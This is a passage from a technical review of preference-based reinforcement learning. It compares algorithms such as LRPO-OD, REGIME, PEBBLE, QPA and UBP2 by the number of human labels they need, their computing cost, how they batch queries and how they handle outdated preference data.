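| C | Rounds | Batches, at most | Judging at 5 seconds per label |
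|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 662 | 15 hours |
| 1 | 20,000 | 100 | 28 hours |
| 9 | 100,000 | 37 | 139 hours |

When answers arrive the next day and each solve takes six seconds, C = 9 is the fastest of the three at about 44 days, compared with 101 days for C = 1. But if each solve takes an hour and the developer has one machine, C = 9 takes more than eleven years of computing, while C = 1 takes a little over two.

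### Why the number of labels stays high

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write that batching significantly reduces the workload of the person who answers. It does reduce interruptions, but the person may still have to make as many judgements. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies how far an algorithm can cut its questions without losing performance. It contains the worst-case proof mentioned earlier, which shows that regret of order √T requires a number of queries proportional to T.

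The proof starts from a simpler problem, in which the program chooses one of several options in every round and decides whether to request information about it. The hard cases are pairs of problems so similar that it takes many answers to tell them apart. With n answers, a program cannot reliably detect a difference in value smaller than about 1/√n. If the best option is better by only that much, the program may keep choosing the wrong one and lose about 1/√n in each of T rounds, or T/√n in total. To keep the total loss down to √T, n has to be of the same order as T. For example, over 10,000 rounds with only 100 answers, an undetected difference of 0.1 could lead to a total loss of about 1,000, ten times the target of 100.

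Batching doesn't help with this, because the argument depends on how much information the answers contain, not when they arrive. However, the argument is about the hardest problems. When the best behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, far fewer answers can be enough, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues expect their way of choosing questions to save labels in such cases.

### Running the training in parallel

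LRPO-OD reduces the number of questions but not the amount of training. It needs one solve in every round and one more per batch for the comparison policy. With 10,000 rounds and 90 batches, this makes about 10,090 solves, slightly more than RPO needs.

Still, the solves within a batch can run in parallel, as in the earlier example with 20 batches, although the paper doesn't discuss this advantage. Between two stops, the program draws every reward from the same Gaussian, so no solve needs the result of another. The comparison policy depends only on the refitted weights, so its training can run alongside the rest.

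The stopping rule complicates this a little, because whether the determinant has grown enough depends on the recorded trajectories. The program therefore doesn't know in advance how many policies a batch will need. It could draw 50 rewards, train 50 policies on separate machines, and then add the resulting pairs to W one at a time until the rule is met. It would discard any leftover pairs, because the next batch has a new estimate and needs new draws. The program should number the draws beforehand and add the pairs in that order. If it added them as the training runs finished, it would favour rewards that are quick to train on, and the pairs would no longer follow the distribution assumed in the proof.

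In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds, LH = 1 and evenly spread comparisons, suppose each solve takes an hour. Training then takes about 14 months on one machine, roughly 11 days on 50 machines, and less than four days with enough machines for the largest batch (more than 600).

### How few batches are enough

Theorists have studied the minimum number of batches needed in a simpler setting called *dueling bandits*, which has K options, no states and nothing to train. In each round the program picks two options, and a noisy comparison indicates which is better. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) allows the program only B batches for its T comparisons. Its example is a search engine that compares two ways of ranking results by mixing them together and recording which links people click. Updating after every click is impractical because so many people search at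 once.

Their simplest algorithm compares every pair of remaining options the same number of times within a batch, and multiplies that number by T^(1/B) for the next batch. It drops an option when another beats it by more than a margin of error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The algorithm assumes only that one option beats each of the others more than half the time.

With a million comparisons and six batches, each surviving pair is compared 10 times in the first batch, 100 times in the second and 1,000 times in the third. An option that narrowly survives the third batch may then be compared 10,000 times with each remaining option in the fourth, although slightly more than 1,000 comparisons would have been enough to eliminate it. With only two batches, the sizes are 1,000 and 1,000,000, so an option that narrowly survives the first can remain until the comparisons run out. This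 waste adds a factor of T^(1/B) to the regret, where T is the total number of comparisons and B is the number of batches. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan also prove a lower bound for every algorithm with at most B batches, which contains the same factor divided by B².

| Batches B | T^(1/B) for T = 1,000,000 | The same divided by B² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 100 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.28 |

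Both bounds also depend on K and on how narrowly the best option beats its closest rival. The lower bound is informative with two or three batches but too weak to be much use with six, so most of the difference between the last two columns in the six-batch row may come from limitations of the proofs.

With about log T batches, or 14 for a million comparisons, T^(1/B) is only 2.7. A follow-up paper, *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022), showed that this many batches can nearly match the best algorithms that update after every comparison. Its algorithm avoids comparing all pairs. In each batch, it picks the option that has so far confidently beaten the most others and compares it with the options it has beaten. It compares the remaining options with every option not yet eliminated, in case one of them is the true winner.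 On several real-world datasets, the algorithm performed almost as well with about log T batches as fully sequential algorithms. The lower bound from the first paper implies that the number of batches can't be much smaller than log T / log log T if regret is to grow only as a power of log T.

Fourteen batches is far fewer than the 90 or more that the theorem allows LRPO-OD, but the two figures rest on different regret standards and assumptions. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan compare their method with algorithms whose regret grows like log T, which is possible when the best option leads by a fixed margin. The bound for LRPO-OD grows like √T and assumes no such margin. Dueling bandits with a fixed margin would need only two batches to meet the weaker √T standard, since T^(1/2) is √T. Control problems may therefore need fewer batches than LRPO-OD uses. But the elimination method doesn't carry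 over directly, because it requires a list of all the options, and even a small control problem can have far too many policies to list.

### Was LRPO-OD the first?

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first approach to support parallel queries in online preference-based reinforcement learning, "even in settings as simple as dueling bandits". They are wrong about dueling bandits. Agarwal and colleagues published *Batched Dueling Bandits* in February 2022, more than three years before Schlaginhaufen and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS, and made a similar claim to be first. The algorithms in that paper fix all the comparisons in a batch before receiving any results, which arrive together. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite neither of the two papers on batched dueling bandits.

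Parallel questions weren't new in reinforcement learning either. The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 already sent pairs of clips to people while the agent kept training, although it had no regret bound. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) present Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The practical version of SPO samples several trajectories from the current policy, has a judge compare every pair, and rewards each trajectory by the share of comparisons it wins. Many labellers could work on these comparisons at once, because the trajectories all exist before the judging starts. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues may still be correct in their narrower claim to the first regret bound for parallel questions with a general RL oracle.

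SPO also avoids the inner solve. LRPO-OD fits a reward and trains a policy almost to the optimum for each draw, whereas SPO updates its policy directly on the win rates and then samples again. Swamy and colleagues designed it this way because no single reward can represent circular preferences, as when a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. SPO searches for a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time, mixing several kinds of behaviour if necessary.

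Because SPO doesn't fit a reward, it needs judgements about every trajectory on which it trains. Ten trajectories make 45 pairs, which a person could judge in just under four minutes at five seconds each. If training took 1,000 updates with ten trajectories each, a person would need more than 62 hours to judge all 45,000 pairs, and the program would have to stop for answers 1,000 times. The judge in SPO can be a person, but Swamy and colleagues also describe using a model trained beforehand on a fixed set of human comparisons, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for people during training.

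## Theory: collecting all behaviour before asking anyone

LRPO-OD has to stop for answers dozens of times because it samples its rewards near its latest estimate. An algorithm that chose its behaviour without any estimate of the reward could record all of it first and then ask all its questions at once. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) propose such an algorithm, REGIME, in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They motivate it with the example of robotics, where earlier methods that kept a person in the training loop were sometimes impractical.

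### REGIME step by step

1. Explore the environment without a reward and learn a model of it, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action.
2. Use the model to predict the average feature vector φ(π) of each policy π. Choose the two policies whose difference, φ(π) − φ(π′), the pairs chosen so far cover least. Add this difference to the design matrix and repeat until there are N pairs.
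3. Run every pair in the real environment and record one trajectory from each policy.
4. Send all N pairs of trajectories to the labellers.
5. Fit the reward weights to the answers by maximum likelihood.
6. Find the best policy for the fitted reward, either in the learned model or with any efficient RL algorithm.

People take part only in step 4, and they can work in parallel. If a training run fails, the developer can change the settings and repeat steps 5 and 6 with the same labels, without calling anyone back.

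The recordings can also be reused, because no reward influenced them. Suppose a developer wants a robot arm to move quickly in a factory and gently in a hospital. Two groups of labellers could judge the same recordings by different standards, and the program would fit a reward to each set of answers. Each reward needs its own labels, and both must be weighted sums of the same features.

### How many labels it needs

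Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within ε of the best possible if the number of labels is at least of order

λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ)/ε².

d is the number of features at each time step, and H is the number of steps. The reward can weight the features differently at every step, so the program has to learn Hd weights. R is an upper bound on the length of the feature vector at one step, and B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector. The theorem requires λ, the starting value of the design matrix, to be at least 4HR², which raises the effective power of H from four to five.

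The squares come from multiplying two errors. The final policy can be worse than the best policy only if the two differ in some direction and the weights are wrong in that direction. With N labels, the remaining uncertainty about any such difference is about √(Hd/N), and the error in the weights is about κ√(Hd). The product is κHd/√N, and setting it equal to ε gives N = κ²H²d²/ε².

The higher powers of H in the theorem come largely from a loose step in the proof, which replaces a sum of error terms with a product larger than any of them. Keeping the sum would give about (κ²H²d² + B²R²H⁴d²)/ε². For ten steps, ten features, κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and B = R = 1, this is 200 million labels instead of 400 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

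The paper is also inconsistent about κ. Its definition covers reward gaps up to r_max, the largest total reward of a trajectory, but its printed formula has 2r_max in the exponent. With r_max = 5, κ is about 150 by the definition and 22,000 by the formula. Because the bound contains κ², the number of labels differs by a factor of more than 20,000.

Without the horizon factors, REGIME's κ²d²/ε² and RPO's κd³/ε² are both one million in this example. But REGIME could send out all its questions together, so 35 people could judge them in a 40-hour week.

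The environment's dynamics do not appear in the label bound because the program learns them in step 1, which needs no labels. According to Zhan and colleagues, *Dueling RL*, the optimistic algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² labelled trajectory pairs in an environment with S states and A actions. REGIME needs as many pairs in total but only κ²d²/ε² labels. With 100 states, 4 actions and the same d, κ and ε, REGIME needs one million labels instead of 41 million.

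The saving depends on the reward being simpler than the environment. If every combination of state and action has its own unrelated reward, then d = SA = 400, and the two bounds become 1.6 billion and 3.2 billion labels, so REGIME saves only half of the labels.

### What the single round costs

Step 2 requires the same kind of convex maximisation that makes optimistic algorithms intractable, and REGIME has to do it once for every pair. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list the REGIME paper among those with this problem.

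Schlaginhaufen and colleagues wrote the pure-exploration version of RPO with a query in every round, but a developer could record all the trajectories first, collect the answers afterwards and fit the weights in the original order. This would work because the algorithm centres its random draws on zero, and their spread depends only on which trajectories the program has compared. The answers affect only the weights for the final policy. The guarantee of about κd³/ε² labels would still apply, and the program would not need a model of the environment. It would still have to train a policy for every pair, so the computing would take as long as before.

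REGIME also needs a very accurate model. For every policy it might use, the average error in the predicted next-state probabilities must be at most ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)), which is about three in a million in the ten-step example. For environments in which known features determine the dynamics linearly, Zhan and colleagues replace the model with direct estimates of each policy's average features. The bound on the number of labels stays the same, but the number of practice episodes is at least of order H⁹d⁵/ε², or 10¹⁶ in the example. These are worst-case bounds, but they show how much the method relies on practice in the environment in place of human labels.

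On a physical robot, this exploration can be slow or dangerous. *UBP2* (2026) learns the dynamics and the reward together online, starting without any recorded behaviour or pretrained model. The paper presents this as a more realistic test of how efficiently a method uses feedback, since earlier methods often relied on previously collected data.

Finally, REGIME uses labels on behaviour that no good policy would show. It chooses all its questions before anyone answers, when any difference between policies might matter, so it has to cover every difference. On the pole task, it might ask people to compare a policy that drops the pole to the left with one that drops it to the right. An adaptive program could stop asking about ways of dropping the pole once a few answers showed that people disliked them all.

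### Comparing single actions

The factor κ² can be very large when total rewards differ widely. Zhan and colleagues therefore analyse a variant in which the labeller sees one state and two actions and says which action is better if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The largest relevant gap is then B_adv, the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward.

The variant needs far fewer labels when the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose a driving task has total rewards of up to 10, but a single steering error lowers the total by at most 1. By the paper's definition, κ falls from about 22,000 to 5.1, so κ² falls by a factor of about 19 million. The total number of labels across all time steps also scales with the horizon as H³ instead of H⁵. If one wrong move can lose the whole reward, as when a robot drives off a ledge, B_adv may equal r_max, in which case κ does not improve.

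The labeller's task is harder, though, because a person comparing two chess moves this way has to know how the game would continue under perfect play, whereas a person comparing two complete games can see the results. The theorem also assumes that the advantage of each action, meaning its value relative to the best action, is a weighted sum of known features. This advantage depends on what happens later, so a few features may not be enough to describe it even when the reward is simple.

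### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline preference learning, the program receives a finished set of comparisons and cannot choose what behaviour they cover. *Coverage* is how well the recorded behaviour represents the policies the program might use. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that offline methods merely move the problem of exploration to whoever collects the data. REGIME solves this by building its own coverage, measured in features. It can therefore evaluate a policy it never ran, as long as the comparisons have tested the features that distinguish that policy from others.

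*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies coverage for language models, treating each response as a single action. It measures coverage by the ratio of how often a policy gives a response to how often the reference model that produced the data gives it. If the reference model gives a response once in 1,000 attempts and a new policy always gives it, the ratio is 1,000. *Global coverage* means this ratio stays below some constant for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies with a small KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own responses.

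DPO, which has no separate reward model, provably needs global coverage. In the counterexample, there are three possible responses and the reference model never gives the third. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response, where π and π_ref are its probabilities under the trained and reference models, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implied rewards of the first two responses are both too low by 0.01. The difference between them is still correct, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. But both probabilities are about 10 percent too low, and the missing probability goes to the third response, which the data don't cover.

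The KL divergence and the penalty are then both infinite. A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the penalty would be finite, but the global coverage constant could be so large that the guarantee is useless.

The alternative is to fit a separate reward model to the same comparisons, let the current policy generate new responses, and score them with the reward model. The program can also use these responses to measure the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and penalise it. Song and colleagues show that local coverage is then enough if the learned rewards are bounded. Local coverage can still be demanding, since a policy with a modest average divergence may give a particular response exponentially more often than the reference model does.

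"Online" here means that the policy generates fresh responses during training. People don't have to label those responses, so all the human labels can come from a single round. Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid called HyPO, which trains with DPO but uses unlabelled responses from the current policy to control the KL divergence. On a summarisation task, the larger of their two models had a win rate of 50.5 percent with HyPO and 44.4 percent with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. HyPO's win rates were still lower than published results for PPO with a separate reward model.

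### Exploring without a reward, but asking in sequence

An algorithm that explores without a reward may still have to ask its questions in stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents BSAD, which learns neither a reward nor a model of the environment. It finds the best actions for the last time step first, then works backwards to the start. At each step, it explores without a reward to reach the states there. In each state it then runs a duel, in which it tries two actions M times each and follows the policy already learned for the later steps. The labeller sees both sets of recordings and says which is better on average.

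A single pair of recordings could be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, an action earns 10 one time in ten and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while the alternative always earns 1. The risky action is better on average, but a labeller who never errs would choose the safe one in nine comparisons out of ten. In a simulation based on this example, BSAD learned the wrong action with sets of M = 2 or 4 recordings and the right one with larger sets. But a person would have to watch all 2M recordings to answer one question.

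BSAD must still collect answers in sequence, because each answer helps determine the next duel in the same state, and the program cannot begin an earlier time step until it has settled the later ones. If the best of four actions wins 60 percent of its duels, the bound allows on the order of 1,600 questions per state. Labellers could judge different states in parallel, but ten time steps would still require up to 16,000 successive rounds, or 44 years if each answer took a day. Batched dueling-bandit methods might need fewer rounds within each time step, but working backwards would still require at least one round for each of the ten steps.

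On the small test problem, BSAD ran in 0.17 seconds and REGIME in 4.6 seconds. A program supplied the answers, so neither time includes waiting for people.

### When one round is enough

One round of questions works best when a few known features determine the reward, the program can explore safely with few resources, and the differences in total reward are moderate. The pole task nearly meets these conditions. The pure-exploration version of RPO performed poorly while exploring, as expected, but its final policy was competitive with one trained on the true reward.

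If the reward is a neural network that learns its own features, the program has no fixed list of directions to cover before it asks people. The trained policy may find behaviour unlike any of the recordings, and the network's scores for such behaviour are unreliable. More unlabelled practice cannot correct those scores, so people have to judge some of the new behaviour.

Large differences in quality make learning from comparisons harder even when the features are known. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain why a program learns little by comparing good responses with a much worse one. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and the program compares each with a poor response whose reward is 0. As in the earlier discussion of κ, the poor response rarely wins, about once in 22,000 comparisons against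 the response with reward 10 and once in 8,100 against the one with reward 9. Telling the good responses apart this way takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons for each. If the program compares them directly, the better one wins 73 percent of the time, and about 20 comparisons are usually enough.

A program that asks for labels only once must choose its comparisons before learning which responses are good, so it has to include close comparisons at every level of quality. REGIME's rule of choosing the most different policies may even favour comparisons in which one response is much better than the other. Chen and colleagues instead replace the opponent at intervals with the policy learned so far, and they prove that the number of samples then grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the range of rewards. Their algorithm asks for labels throughout training, but a developer with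 slow labellers could try the same idea in a few large rounds, using the policy trained after each round as the opponent in the next.

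## Simulation experiments: computing time, label counts and the cost of outdated data

The theoretical bounds often run to millions of labels because they have to hold for the hardest problems. Experiments show how many labels an algorithm uses on one problem and how long its computing takes. Most use a synthetic labeller to answer the queries. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used one in *PEBBLE* because it replies immediately, which makes experiments faster, and because the reward it looks up also measures how well the agent has learned the task. They ran each test ten times. With 1,400 labels per run and five seconds per label, a person would need more than 19 hours to label all ten runs of one method on one task.

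Synthetic labellers answer instantly, so experiments with them can't measure how much time an algorithm would lose waiting for people. A program that stops for answers 1,000 times looks as fast as one that stops ten times. Synthetic labellers also never get tired or change their minds, and most of those described below never make mistakes. If one clip has a total reward of 7.01 and the other 7.00, these error-free labellers always pick the first, though a person would probably see no difference. People would therefore probably have to give more labels than these experiments report.

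### Six seconds per round

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues ran their pole experiment in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator from Nvidia. Besides RPO and LRPO-OD, they tested LRPO, which postpones its questions as LRPO-OD does but then asks about every stored pair once. The task's built-in reward supplied the answers. Each run had 30 rounds. In every round, the program trained for 30 PPO steps and recorded five trajectories from each of the two policies, which made five comparisons. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

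The 30 rounds took about 2 minutes and 50 seconds on one desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, or just under six seconds per round. A person who needed five seconds per comparison would take 25 seconds to judge a round's five pairs, so on this task RPO's labelling would take more than four times as long as its computing. If each round's labels came back the next day, the 30 rounds would take about a month.

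All three algorithms performed nearly as well as PPO with the true reward. LRPO-OD used significantly fewer labels than RPO, which needed up to 150. It also performed best of the three, even though its regret bound is worse than RPO's. Exploring with outdated estimates seems to have done little harm on a task this small.

The preference-based runs needed few labels but much more simulation than the reference run. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues calculate the 4.9 million true rewards in their reference run as 24 × 4,096 × 50, which appears to mean 24 time steps in each of 4,096 simulated carts for each of 50 PPO steps. The preference-based runs took 900 PPO steps. If the other settings were the same, they used about 88 million time steps, 18 times as many as the reference run. A graphics card can simulate these in minutes because it runs thousands of carts at once. A single real cart making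 50 decisions per second would need about 20 days.

With 30 rounds, the theory requires each policy to be within 1/√30, or about 0.18, of the best possible value for the drawn reward. The experiment doesn't show whether 30 PPO steps achieve this, so a near-optimal solve may take longer than six seconds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple control tasks with synthetic feedback, and a harder task could need much more time per solve.

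### Continuing one policy instead of starting over

Practical systems for harder tasks often keep a single policy and continue training it whenever the reward changes. The total computing time is then roughly that of one long training run, however often the system collects labels. But the policy is seldom near-optimal for the current reward, so proofs like the one for RPO no longer apply.

PEBBLE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, begins with 10,000 time steps of practice without labels, during which the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Without this practice, the first queries would show clips of random movement, and a person could hardly say which was better. Labelling sessions then follow at regular intervals. In each session, the program collects labels for several pairs of clips and refits three reward networks to all the labels so far.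 It then continues training the same policy.

The training algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which, unlike PPO, stores the agent's experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. However, the stored rewards come from earlier reward models. Suppose the first model gave a robot 0.8 for leaning forward, and after another hundred answers the new model gives it 0.1. SAC would keep learning from the 0.8 each time it drew that step from the buffer. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step after each session. This requires no new simulation or labels, because the stored states and actions are still correct.

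Lee and colleagues found that recalculating the rewards significantly improved the performance of a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 labels. Practice without labels improved it further. On this task and two others, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, 1,400 labels were enough to match SAC with the true reward, and a person could give that many in just under two hours. For comparison, they rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO and gave it up to 2,100 labels, but it didn't match PPO with the true reward.

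In PEBBLE's published procedure, training pauses during each labeling session until all the answers arrive, so the total delay depends on how the developer divides the labels into sessions. If 1,400 labels were collected in 14 sessions of 100, and each session's answers took a day, training would be paused for two weeks.

Lee and colleagues also acted as labellers. They used 50 answers to teach one simulated agent to swing a pole, another 50 to teach a second agent to do a backflip, and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Each behaviour took at most an hour of a person's time. These counts are encouraging, but the labellers had designed the algorithm and knew clearly what they wanted.

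### Label counts for a robot arm

Tasks that involve handling objects usually need more labels. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested PEBBLE on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. They also tested a version with an exploration bonus. Both versions train three reward networks on the same answers, but the second also rewards the agent for actions on which the networks disagree. This bonus shrinks during training, so the learned reward gradually accounts for more of the total.

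The table shows the success rate at the end of training on four of the tasks, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Task | Labels | Judging at 5 seconds per label | Success of PEBBLE | Success with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 14 hours | 98% ± 8 | 100% ± 0 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 7 hours | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 2 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 14 hours | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
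| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 7 hours | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 7 hours | 66% ± 42 | 80% ± 40 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 3.5 hours | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 5.6 hours | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 2.8 hours | 90% ± 20 | 100% ± 0 |

On these four tasks, halving the number of labels lowered PEBBLE's average by at most ten percentage points. On a fifth, closing a door, the average fell from 100 percent with 1,000 labels to 80 percent with 500. That drop is half the standard deviation between the five runs with 500 labels, which was 40 points. Five runs produce exactly this average and standard deviation if four always succeed and one never does, so some runs seem to fail completely. On the door-unlocking task, doubling the labels did not prevent this. A developer with a slow labeller might do better to train several agents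 from the same answers and keep the best one. This would need more computing but no more waiting for the labeller, provided that all the agents could learn from one agent's comparisons.

The bonus raised the average in every row where PEBBLE had room to improve. With only five runs, though, some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Correct answers about the wrong behaviour

PEBBLE's replay buffer goes back to the start of training, and any clips in it can be shown to a labeller for comparison. For example, a labeller might compare two early clips, one of a robot falling over slowly and one of it falling quickly, and prefer the slow fall. This answer is still correct after the robot has learned to walk, but it is then of little use for improving the robot's walking. Comparisons of behaviour that the current policy no longer produces are *outdated data*.

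Programs that choose the pairs on which their reward models disagree often do only slightly better than programs that choose at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, think outdated data explain this. Reward models tend to disagree about unusual behaviour, which the agent may have no reason to repeat. A person's answer about it then improves the reward model overall, but not for the behaviour the policy is learning from. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that choosing uncertain pairs helped the four-legged robot but made no difference on their two simpler tasks.

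To demonstrate the problem, Hu and colleagues used PEBBLE to train an agent to move around a 10-by-10-unit square and reach a goal as quickly as possible. They compared three ways of choosing queries. Choosing at random and choosing by disagreement both tended to select clips from places the current policy rarely visited. Choosing only recent clips led to significantly better performance.

Their method for larger tasks, QPA (query–policy alignment), changes PEBBLE in three ways:

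- It chooses queries at random from recent trajectories only, usually the last ten.
- It takes half of the experience for each training update from these recent trajectories and the other half from the whole buffer.
- It cuts each labelled pair of clips into shorter pairs and reuses the labeller's answer for them. This gives the reward model more examples, although the better clip need not be better in every part.

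QPA uses one reward model instead of three because it doesn't measure disagreement. With the same number of labels on the same schedule, it clearly outperformed PEBBLE on all six locomotion tasks that Hu and colleagues tried. It also outperformed SURF, an extension of PEBBLE in which the reward model labels additional pairs itself. Asking about recent behaviour helped alone, but most of the improvement came from combining it with the change to the training updates. When Hu and colleagues took 20 or 50 percent of the queries from the whole buffer instead, performance fell.

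This appears to contradict the theory of asking all questions in one round, where an algorithm such as REGIME covers every kind of behaviour in advance. REGIME relies on a short list of known features, so comparing two falls can provide information about a weight that also matters for walking, whereas what a neural network learns about falls may not carry over to walking. LRPO-OD is somewhere in between. It never goes back to the start of training for its questions, but late in a long project a batch can still cover hundreds of rounds.

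QPA makes the agent more dependent on a steady supply of answers. On some tasks, it initially learned faster than SAC with the true reward, but it stopped improving after the labels ended. A likely reason is that its reward model is accurate mainly for behaviour the labeller has judged, and the policy eventually moves beyond that behaviour. When Hu and colleagues allowed more labels and spread them over all of training, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and on one task it reached a higher score. This remedy for outdated data therefore works better with many labelling sessions, which is inconvenient if each one means a day's wait.

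If a labeller is slow, recent behaviour can also become outdated before the answer arrives. Ten new trajectories replace everything in QPA's recent buffer, and a simulator can usually produce them in much less than a day. If the agent keeps training while it waits, an answer that arrives the next day would then concern behaviour that is too old for QPA to ask about. If the agent stops training instead, the answer is still relevant, but a day of training is lost. Hu and colleagues used a program that answered immediately, so their experiments don't test which is worse.

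### Planning while the labels last

An agent can also respond to new answers by planning, without first retraining its policy, as in *UBP2*. At every time step, the agent uses its learned model of the environment to simulate many sequences of actions. It scores each sequence by the predicted reward, with bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the long-term value. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and plans again. After a labelling session, the next plan can use the new reward, although the estimate of long-term value takes longer to adjust.

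Planning at every step takes a lot of computing. On three tasks, planning 11 steps ahead gave better results than planning 7, and the paper suggests that even longer plans might help but would need significantly more computing. Planning also moves part of the elapsed time from solving to running the agent. A physical robot would have to finish each plan before its next movement. The agent therefore plans only until it has used up its labels, then switches to a learned policy that chooses actions quickly.

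The experiments cover ten Meta-World tasks, with a program answering the preference queries from the true reward. Averaged over a million time steps of training, UBP2 succeeded in 76.1 percent of attempts. The same planner without the uncertainty bonuses and with ordinary query selection reached 62.6 percent, and PEBBLE's successor with the exploration bonus reached 60.8 percent. Because these figures are averages over all of training, a method scores higher if it learns quickly as well as if it ends up with a good policy.

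Removing one component at a time shows where the improvement comes from:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about long-term value | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
| Without its way of choosing queries | 69.3% |

Exploring the unknown parts of the environment helped much more than exploring the unknown parts of the reward. This is convenient for developers with slow labellers, because an agent can learn how objects move without asking anyone. But the results on individual tasks vary a lot, and each reduced version had only five runs.

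UBP2 chooses its queries from the whole replay buffer, which Hu and colleagues found harmful. The two results can both be right. Hu and colleagues point out that a search through the whole buffer finds good behaviour only by chance, but UBP2 ranks the stored pairs by predicted reward and uncertainty combined, so it favours clips that already look good. The policy is being trained to produce such behaviour, so an old clip of it may be more useful than a recent clip of a failure. None of these experiments compared the two selection rules within the same algorithm, so this explanation is a guess.

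### Language models with 64 answers per update

Outdated data are a problem for language models too, because a model's responses change as it trains. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how many fewer labels a developer needs when updating often. They used Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. In place of a person, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences chooses between two responses. It scores both, converts the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and draws its choice at random according to that probability. It therefore sometimes picks the response with the lower score, unlike the scripted labellers in the robot experiments.

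Their most efficient method repeats four steps:

1. Take 64 prompts and generate 16 responses to each with the current model.
2. For each prompt, choose the pair of responses whose comparison is most uncertain. One hundred small networks predict the probability that the first response wins, and the program picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.
3. Collect the 64 answers and adjust the reward model slightly.
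4. Adjust the language model slightly, using the reward model's scores for responses to these prompts and to 64 others that the labeller never sees.

One of their examples shows why the second step matters. A prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least useful pair to compare is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because both mean the same thing. The most useful pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", because the labeller's choice shows which judgement they prefer.

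Frequent small updates can make training unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. In the standard update, the signal for a response is its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If one response has a 70 percent chance, it gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Adding a small positive number to both signals prevented the collapse. If that number were 0.05, the signals would become +0.25 and −0.15. The alternatives were to go back to an earlier version of the model or train more slowly, and both led to worse results.

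With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched an offline method that used 200,000. The offline method generates every response with the original model, collects all the labels, fits a reward model and then trains the language model. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from the combination of fresh responses, the more stable update and the choice of uncertain pairs.

These results agree with those of Hu and colleagues on the value of asking about current behaviour. Choosing uncertain pairs helped here but was of little use in the robot experiments. This may be because Asghari and colleagues take the pairs only from responses that the current model has just produced, whereas in the robot experiments they came from everything the agent had ever done. Uncertainty may be a good way to choose queries once the program has excluded outdated behaviour.

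Asghari and colleagues also claim that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. For each method, they fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. If two methods follow such curves, the number of offline labels needed to match n online labels is proportional to a power of n. To get from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at a million, this power has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be only about 230 times. A small error in the fitted curves could thus change the prediction considerably.

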